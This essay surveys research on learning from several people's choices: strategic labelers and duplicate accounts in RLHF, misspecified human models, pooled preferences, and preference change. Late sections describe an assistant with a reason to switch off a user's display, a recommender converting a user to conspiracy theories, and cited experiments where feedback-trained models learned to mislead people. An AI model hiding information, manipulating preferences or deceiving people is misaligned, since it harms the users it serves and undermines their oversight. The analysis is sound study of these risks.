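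The Boltzmann model describes noisy behaviour, so it meets the first condition if the noise makes people's intended choices hard to observe. The second condition holds if the assistant controls one thermostat, but fails if it controls a heater at every desk, because each new employee then adds another setting. Ana's readings could still affect the heater beside her, and the neighbour who shares its warmth, however large the company grew.

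Green reaches a related conclusion in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* about firms that might cooperate to keep prices high. When a market has many firms, they can't sustain that cooperation without extraordinarily precise information, because each firm's behavior is too hard to observe. An assistant that records every button press has much better information about individuals than a typical firm has about its rivals.

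### One liar among a hundred labelers

Kleine Buening and colleagues show how badly the defence can fail for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their model, k labelers each compare n pairs of possible behaviours. Labeler i's reward is a sum of known features, such as an answer's accuracy or length, weighted by a vector θ_i. An honest labeler chooses from each pair by the Boltzmann rule, using her true weights. A strategic one uses false weights, so her choices look exactly like those of an honest person with different tastes. The system tries to maximise average reward.

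A small example shows why a labeler would lie. Option a scores ½ on each of two features, while option b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. One labeler cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. If both answer honestly, the system picks a, which is worth ½ to each. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the system picks b, and she gets ¾. The problem remains if the system instead maximises the smallest reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar example in which the same lie changes that system's choice from a to b.

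With many labelers, a single lie can still ruin the result. Their construction works like this choice between two plans for refurbishing an office of 101 people:

- Plan A scores 0.99 on daylight and nothing on anything else.
- Plan B has no daylight, scores 0.01 on how close Ana sits to the printer and scores 1 on having a blue carpet.

A hundred people give daylight a weight of 1. Ana gives the printer a weight of 1, and nobody cares about the carpet. The true totals are 99 for plan A and 0.01 for plan B. If Ana claims to care only about a blue carpet, with a weight of 100, plan B appears to be worth 100 and wins. The worst-case result mentioned earlier, for a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, rests on a lie of this kind and holds even with unlimited data.

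Ana can do this because the system lets her claim a weight as large as everyone else's combined. In the proof, the maximum weight is B, while each honest labeler's weight is B/(k − 1). If the system limited everybody to a weight of 1, Ana's lie would add only 1 to plan B's total, without changing the result. The thermostat's limited range provides the same kind of protection. Without it, one person among 100 could get exactly 24 °C by dialling 184.

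Limiting the weights also has a drawback, because some people do care more than others. Someone with a medical need for warmth may have a weight of 5, which the system would cut to 1.

### What strategyproofness costs as the group grows

A designer could insist on a method under which nobody ever gains by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The guarantee therefore gets worse as more people take part.

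The proof turns the learning problem into a vote, so that Gibbard's theorems apply. If one labeler is a dictator, the method picks her favourite option even when it is worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, while her second choice is worth almost 1 to her and 1 to each of the others. With 100 labelers, the method would then pick an option with a total value of 1 instead of one worth almost 100.

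Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help. In the proof's second case, each labeler has a different favourite, but they all share a second choice that they value almost as much. A randomly chosen dictator picks their own favourite, which nobody else values. Gibbard also allows procedures that choose between two fixed options, but if there are many options, those two will rarely include the shared second choice.

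Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore add an assumption about what the system can do: it can raise or lower every feature independently of the others. An assistant with separate controls for the blinds and the radio satisfies this, but a choice between two fixed refurbishment plans does not. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights by maximum likelihood, and put a margin of error around the estimate.
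2. For every combination of weights within those margins, take the median weight for each feature separately.
3. Score each possible policy by the lowest value that any of these medians gives it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

With perfect estimates, honesty is a dominant strategy. Since rewards are weighted sums and the features can vary independently, the best policy pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction given by the sign of its median weight. If Ana wants the blinds open and the median weight is already on that side, she has what she wants. If the median is on the closed side, exaggerating her wish for open blinds won't move it to the other side. In the refurbishment example, her claim about the carpet wouldn't change the median, because 100 of the 101 weights are zero.

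Estimates from real comparisons contain errors, which can push a median to the wrong side of zero and leave a small incentive to lie. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i's gain from lying is at most a constant times

κ_i √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features and κ_i measures how poorly her comparisons cover the policies that the system might adopt. Methods that assume honesty usually need good coverage of only the best policy. Here a lie could lead to any policy, so the comparisons have to cover them all.

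The number of labelers, k, appears only inside the logarithm, so increasing it makes the bound slightly worse. With ten features and δ = 0.05, going from 100 labelers to 10,000 raises the bound by about 12%. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each labeler halves it, so the guarantee comes from knowing each person well rather than from having a large group.

The loss in average reward has a separate bound, which holds if labelers are honest or if they follow any weakly dominant strategy. Up to constants, it is

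√(d log(k/δ) / k) + k κ* √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* is the worst labeler's coverage of the best policy. The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second grows with k. To make the second term vanish as well, n has to increase faster than k². Going from 10 labelers to 100 thus requires at least 100 times as many comparisons from each person, or 1,000 times as many in total, just to keep that term from growing. This is an upper limit on the loss, so the method may need less data in practice.

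The first term also relies on a lemma that does not hold for all preferences. The proof assumes that the median and the mean converge as the group grows, but they can remain different when preferences are skewed. If 60 people value open blinds at 1 and 40 people who suffer from glare value them at −3, with the signs reversed for closed blinds, then open blinds have the higher median value. Yet opening them gives a total of −60, while closing them would give +60. With 6,000 and 4,000 people, the mistake would be a hundred times as large in total but the same per person.

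The same problem arises with the thermostat. Using the median report would set the room to 24 °C and produce a total loss of 640, while averaging the reports gives 448 even when everybody exaggerates. But nobody can gain by misreporting when the median is used, so the assistant is more likely to learn what each person wants.

### Blocs and duplicate accounts

All these guarantees assume that only one person changes her behaviour. A group that acts together can have a large influence at any scale. If the 60 people who want 24 °C agree to dial 26.67 °C while the other 40 stay honest, the room goes to 24 °C and the total loss is 640. The same agreement would work for 60% of a city.

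If the forty defend themselves by dialling 16, the sixty cannot push the room above 23.2 °C. Renault and Trannoy note that at the equilibrium of an averaging vote, no coalition can change its votes in a way that benefits all its members. Blocs are therefore most dangerous when the rest of the group votes honestly, which is the situation that the defence from large numbers is supposed to bring about.

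A smaller bloc has a smaller effect, but it can still make lying worthwhile for people who would not lie alone. If ten of the people who want 24 dial 28, the room warms by 0.4 °C and each of them gains 1.12, well above the 0.2 she loses to embarrassment. Each member would still rather leave the lying to the other nine, since her own reading adds only about 0.1 to her comfort, less than she loses to embarrassment. The bloc therefore needs loyalty or some way to check that members keep their word.

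Taking medians doesn't always stop such deals. In an office with three equally large groups, the assistant decides separately about the blinds and the radio:

| | Blinds open | Radio on |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Group 2 | −1 | +1.5 |
| Group 3 | −1 | −1 |

Reversing a setting flips the sign of its value to each person. If everyone is honest, the blinds are closed and the radio is off. Members of the first two groups then get −0.5 each, and members of the third get 2. If the first two groups agree to ask for both open blinds and the radio, their members get 0.5 each, members of the third group get −2, and average welfare falls from 1/3 to −1/3. The first two groups gain by lying together, although no single person could have gained by lying alone.

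One person with many accounts can act as a bloc with no risk that members defect. In the office of 100, somebody who wants 24 °C could get exactly that by controlling 40 accounts, all set to 28 °C, while the others stay honest. A median rule is also vulnerable, since someone who wants 20 °C could add 21 false accounts, which would give the side that wants 20 °C 61 readings against 60 and move the room from 24 °C to 20 °C. Strategyproofness protects against false readings, but not against one person submitting many readings under different names.

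The pranksters who corrupted Tay relied on both the extremity and the number of their messages. Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from behaviour that has real consequences, mainly to counter the extremity. An assistant that keeps one belief per person can stop people from gaining extra weight by repeating themselves, but only if it knows which accounts belong to the same person.

Another approach is to assume that some of the data is corrupt. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite methods that assume an attacker can alter a fixed fraction of the comparisons, and in some cases can only reverse the answers. The designer doesn't need a theory of what the attacker wants, but has to guess how large the fraction might be. In an office, the payroll lists who should have a dial. A public chatbot that accepts anonymous accounts has no such list, so the designer can't tell how many people are behind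 a million users.

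## Errors that remain when nobody acts strategically

Even if every account belongs to a different person and everyone chooses as the non-strategic model assumes, the assistant can still choose badly, because people's choices show what they like best more clearly than how much they like it.

### First choices can hide a good compromise

Fickinger and colleagues also analyse sincere people in the setting of their July 2020 paper, where people take turns controlling a shared system. Each person's rewards for the options add up to 1. The assistant's regret is the total shortfall in average reward compared with always picking the best option for the group.

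The assistant lets people choose for a while and then commits to one option. In the limit where β goes to infinity, so that people never make mistakes, a single person always picks her favourite. The assistant copies her and has no regret. With several people, Fickinger and colleagues prove that some preferences make regret grow in proportion to the number of steps. These preferences have that effect:

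| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.45 |

Ana always picks A and Ben always picks B, so, as in the earlier example of honest demonstrations, nobody reveals the best compromise, C. If the assistant commits to A or B, it loses 0.175 per step, or 175 over 1,000 steps.

Guessing that C is a good compromise would not solve the problem. Suppose instead that Ana's favourite were worth 0.9 to her and C only 0.1, and likewise for Ben. Their choices would be the same, but C would be worth 0.1 on average and A or B 0.45. An assistant that can't tell these cases apart minimizes its worst-case expected loss by committing to C with probability one third, which gives a loss of about 0.117 per step in both cases. Asking for full rankings would not help either, since Ana ranks the options A, C, B in both.

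The thermostat example has this problem too. The assistant can work out from ideals of 20 and 24 °C that 22 °C is a good compromise only because the model already assumes that discomfort grows with the square of the distance from the ideal. If Ben were equally happy anywhere between 20 and 28 °C, the best setting would be 20 °C, but the assistant could not learn that from his ideal temperature alone.

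Mistakes can supply the missing information, as they did with the noisy teachers that Barnett and colleagues studied. At β = 5, Ana picks A 60% of the time, C 36% and B 4%. If A were worth 0.9 and C 0.1, she would pick A 97% of the time and C 2%. An assistant that knows β can therefore tell the two cases apart and find the compromise.

The more reliably people choose, the longer this takes. With the values in the table, Ana picks C about once in 150 choices at β = 50 and once in 22,000 at β = 100.

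The method also relies on people making the mistakes that the Boltzmann rule predicts. Suppose C is worth only 0.1 less than A to Ana. She always intends to pick A, but her finger slips one time in ten and lands on B or C with equal probability. An assistant that assumes β = 5 will conclude that B and C are worth the same to her, both 0.58 less than A.

### A wrong β gives people unequal weight

Freedman and colleagues turn choice frequencies into differences in value by inverting the Boltzmann rule. If a person picks one option over another with probability P, the difference in value is

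(1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P)).

Someone who picks A over B 88% of the time values A about 2 units more than B if β is 1, but only about 1 unit more if β is 2. The assistant's estimate of the difference in value is the true difference multiplied by the true β and divided by the assumed β.

If the assistant misjudges how much each person cares by the same proportion, its ranking of options by total value doesn't change. The error still matters when the assistant weighs people's comfort against something with a known cost, such as heating. If β is too low, the assistant overestimates how much people care and spends too much on their comfort.

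Errors in β that differ between people can change which option the assistant chooses. Suppose Ana prefers open blinds and picks them 88% of the time, while Ben prefers closed blinds and picks them 82% of the time. An assistant that assumes β = 1 for both estimates that open blinds are worth 2 more to Ana and closed blinds 1.5 more to Ben, so it opens them. If β = 1 is right for Ben but Ana is a more careful chooser with β = 2, her true difference is only 1, so the assistant has given her preference twice its proper weight and should have closed the blinds.

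Careful people thus gain influence without trying to, and people who are distracted or find the panel hard to use lose it. The loss from a wrong choice between two options is at most the total error in the estimated differences. Here the error is 1 and the loss is 0.5.

If Ana picks the better of two items more consistently than Ben, she may be more careful, or she may care more about which one she gets. If the assistant assumes the wrong explanation, more observations of the same kind do not correct the error, because the choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the rewards. The earlier method for comparing teachers' β values doesn't help either, because it requires them to share one utility function.

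A designer can separate the two by fixing the scale of everybody's rewards. If each person's rewards add up to 1 and the worst option is worth 0, Ana's choice frequencies in the first example are consistent only with β = 5. But this assumes that everybody cares equally overall, which is a judgement about how to compare people and would be unfair to somebody with a medical need for warmth.

### How far a wrong model can lead

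β is only one of the things that a designer can get wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person always leads to a nearly correct estimate of her reward. They measured the error in the model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters.

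If actions can vary continuously, even a small error in the assistant's model of a person can provably cause a large error in the reward it infers. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that limit but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error of more than half the largest possible squared distance between two parameters.

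In one example, a person takes a single action between 0 and 1 and has a reward parameter in the same range. People with a high parameter tend to choose high actions, so an assistant that sees an action of 0.9 infers a parameter close to 1. But people with a parameter below 0.001 might be strongly drawn to a tiny range of actions around 0.9. If the range is narrow enough, their overall behaviour hardly differs from the model, yet an action in that range is strong evidence for a parameter near 0.

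Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the point the assistant observes, so Hong and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result for cases where the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter has already made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the model and the person, where c measures the strength of the concavity.

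The bound that Hong and colleagues derive on the divergence for this kind of error can be very loose. If there are four actions, rewards are at most 1, and the person's discount factor is 0.9 while the model assumes 0.89, the bound is 7.3.

Hong and colleagues' experiments give better grounds for optimism. Ten people tried to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad whose position the learner had to infer. They tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate these people and mixed it in growing proportions with a model of a near-optimal pilot. The closer the mixture was to the people's real behaviour, the smaller the error in the inferred position. All the results concern one reward function, so they do not cover the unequal weights that arise when an assistant adds up several people's rewards.

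Other mistakes about people can matter more than noise. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested an assistant that treated people with various biases as Boltzmann-rational planners with β = 10. Using the wrong model impaired the assistant's inferences far more than the biases did when it knew about them. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a more distant one. The assistant assumes she considered both, so it concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. The non-strategic model usually treats people as myopic, which can cause the opposite mistake. If a far-sighted person walks past a small reward on the way to a larger one, the assistant may conclude that she doesn't want the small one.

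An assistant can also be wrong about which options a person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because she could not properly evaluate the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this infers that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the robot's belief moves strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants. In the office, if a faulty dial doesn't go below 24 °C, Ana will set it to 24, and the assistant will infer that she and Ben agree.

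### Many people treated as one

So far the assistant has known who made each choice, but systems that train language models usually pool everyone's answers. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a single Boltzmann model cannot in general represent a mixture of different Boltzmann-rational people. They also prove that no method can learn from anonymous comparisons which option has the highest average reward, even with unlimited data.

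With enough data, the usual training methods instead rank options by their Borda count, which is how often an option wins against alternatives drawn from the training data. The result can depend on how noisy people are. In an example with two equally large groups, the options have these values:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
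| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Option 2 has the highest average value. At β = 1, however, option 1 wins 53.6% of its comparisons with the other two options and option 2 wins 51.1%, so the system ranks option 1 first. If people have the same values but choose more noisily, with β = 0.5, option 1 wins 52.0% and option 2 wins 53.4%, so the system correctly ranks option 2 first. The ranking also depends on how developers choose the comparisons. At β = 1, the system ranks option 2 above option 1 if option 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives, but below it if option 3 makes up 4%.

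Pooling can also favour a compromise that few people want. Suppose one group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0, while a second group has the reverse preferences. A third group values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average and medium ones only 1, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count. The assistant therefore chooses a compromise that only one group prefers, and only slightly, because a weak preference can win a comparison almost as often as a strong one. In the earlier example with Ana and Ben, it missed a compromise that both liked almost as much as their favourites.

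Shirali and colleagues found similar effects in estimates based on real opinions. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer to 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top-ranked answer for 136.

The loss from pooling can be large when people rarely make mistakes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it by dividing the best possible average utility by the average that a method achieves. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

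(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. The ratio is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10.

The loss can come from a majority's weak preferences offsetting a minority's strong ones. Suppose β = 5 and 20% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special option is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08, but every comparison splits almost exactly 50:50, so the answers contain almost no information about which option is special.

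Gölz and colleagues point out that an assistant could avoid this loss if it saw one person make each comparison many times, because it could then recover the differences between her utilities. The POMDP with a separate belief for each person can do this, but it needs the value of each person's β and enough answers from each person.

### Limiting what people see

An assistant that plans with a fixed model of a person can misread her choices, and it can also change what she sees so that her fixed rule produces better decisions or more useful evidence. Emmons and colleagues study when the best assistant would change what the human sees in games where the two share a reward.

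In one example, a user picks one of two machines on a shared computer cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is designed for graphics processors and a little about the brand of its ordinary processor. Neither machine is designed for graphics processors, so if she is myopic, her choice only reveals which brand she prefers. The assistant will later choose a machine for her and needs to know her preference about graphics processors. Its best policy is to make one machine look as if it were designed for them and see which she picks.

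If the user planned ahead, she could use her choice as a signal, for example by picking the first machine to mean that she wants graphics processors. She and the assistant would need to agree on that code beforehand. A simpler solution is to let her tell the assistant what she wants. Emmons and colleagues prove that free communication in both directions removes the need to hide or disguise anything, even if she is myopic.

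Noise can give the assistant a reason to withhold information even when it knows nothing the user doesn't. Suppose the user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

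1. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average. She picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^−4), or 98.2%, so her expected reward is 0.982 × 4 = 3.93.
2. With the full page, she picks the better setting 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7. Her expected reward is (0.731 × 1 + 0.999 × 7)/2 = 3.86.

The assistant therefore does better by showing her only the summary. The calculation doesn't include the length of the page, although Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long page is easier to misread. The full page does worse only because the Boltzmann rule makes her choose more randomly when she learns that little is at stake. A real person who has just read which setting is better might well choose it anyway.

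The conclusion also depends on β:

| β | Expected reward with summary | Expected reward with full page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

If the designer assumes β = 1 but the user's real β is 0.5, the assistant will withhold the full page when she would be better off with it.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products. She could see one attribute of each product, and the assistant could see a second attribute of two of them. The assistant could communicate only by hiding products from her. When she chose almost at random (β = 0.01), the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which in effect made the choice for her. As β increased, hiding products did more harm, because it also prevented her from using what she knew.

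That paper considers only one human, so the assistant hides information only for that person's benefit. With several people, it might hide information from one to benefit another. Suppose an office is at 22 °C, Ana prefers 20 °C and Ben prefers 24 °C, and each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual and preferred temperatures. Ana presses "cooler" whenever her display shows more than 20, and each press cools the room by half a degree. One press reduces her loss from 4 to 2.25 but raises Ben's from 4 to 6.25, so the total rises from 8 to 8.5. An assistant that minimises the total loss therefore has a reason to switch off Ana's display if it can. Its model predicts that she will then stop pressing, but she may instead notice what the assistant is doing and press more often.

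### Preferences that the assistant changes

The POMDP for several people assumes that their reward parameters never change. But people's preferences do change, and the assistant may be one of the causes. For example, somebody who works in a cool room for months may get used to it.

A change in a person's ideal can mislead the assistant even if the assistant did not cause it, because the assistant treats new readings as noisy measurements of an unchanging ideal. In the dial example with a flat prior, if Ana gives 100 readings around 20 °C and then ten around a new ideal of 22 °C, the assistant's estimate rises only to 20.2 °C.

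A designer can account for changing preferences by adding transition probabilities for the reward parameters, and the problem is still a POMDP. But as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the designer must still make the harder decision of which judgement counts when a person would judge the same event differently before and after the change.

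Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He would hate the first exposure, which is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure is worth 100. If the system adds up Bob's rewards, judging each by his preferences at the time, the total from converting him is positive from the third exposure onwards. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement have an objective close to this one.

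A more general theorem covers a person with two possible reward functions, where one action by the system irreversibly changes the first into the second. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, every optimal policy over a long enough period will make the change.

When people have conflicting aims, an assistant has an extra reason to change their preferences, because making them want the same thing can raise social welfare. Suppose Ben's ideal would fall from 24 to 20 °C after 30 days in a room at 20. The total loss would be 16 per day during those 30 days, instead of 8 at the usual compromise of 22 °C, and zero afterwards. The plan breaks even after 60 days, and over several years it looks far better than compromising. But by Ben's original preferences, he loses 16 every day.

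An assistant planning with the fixed-reward-parameter POMDP would not choose this plan, because its model does not allow for Ben adapting. For the same reason, it would not detect whether its ordinary decisions were changing him. Systems that learn by trial and error from people's reactions lack even this accidental protection, because they can learn strategies that work by changing people without having a model of how people change. Emmons and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which language models optimised for human feedback learned to mislead people.

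Judging everything by a person's original preferences can also do harm. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him and try to convert him back if he loses interest. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him in that life after he has come to hate it.

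Shortening the assistant's planning horizon helps only in some cases. It removes the reason to convert Bob, which brings a benefit only after three steps. But an assistant that considers only the next step will always choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click but reduces the user's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious of their own proposals allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. Extending the rule to several people who disagree would make it even stricter. If doing nothing leaves the office at 22 °C, any other temperature between 20 and 24 makes either Ana or Ben worse off, so the assistant could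 never change the setting.
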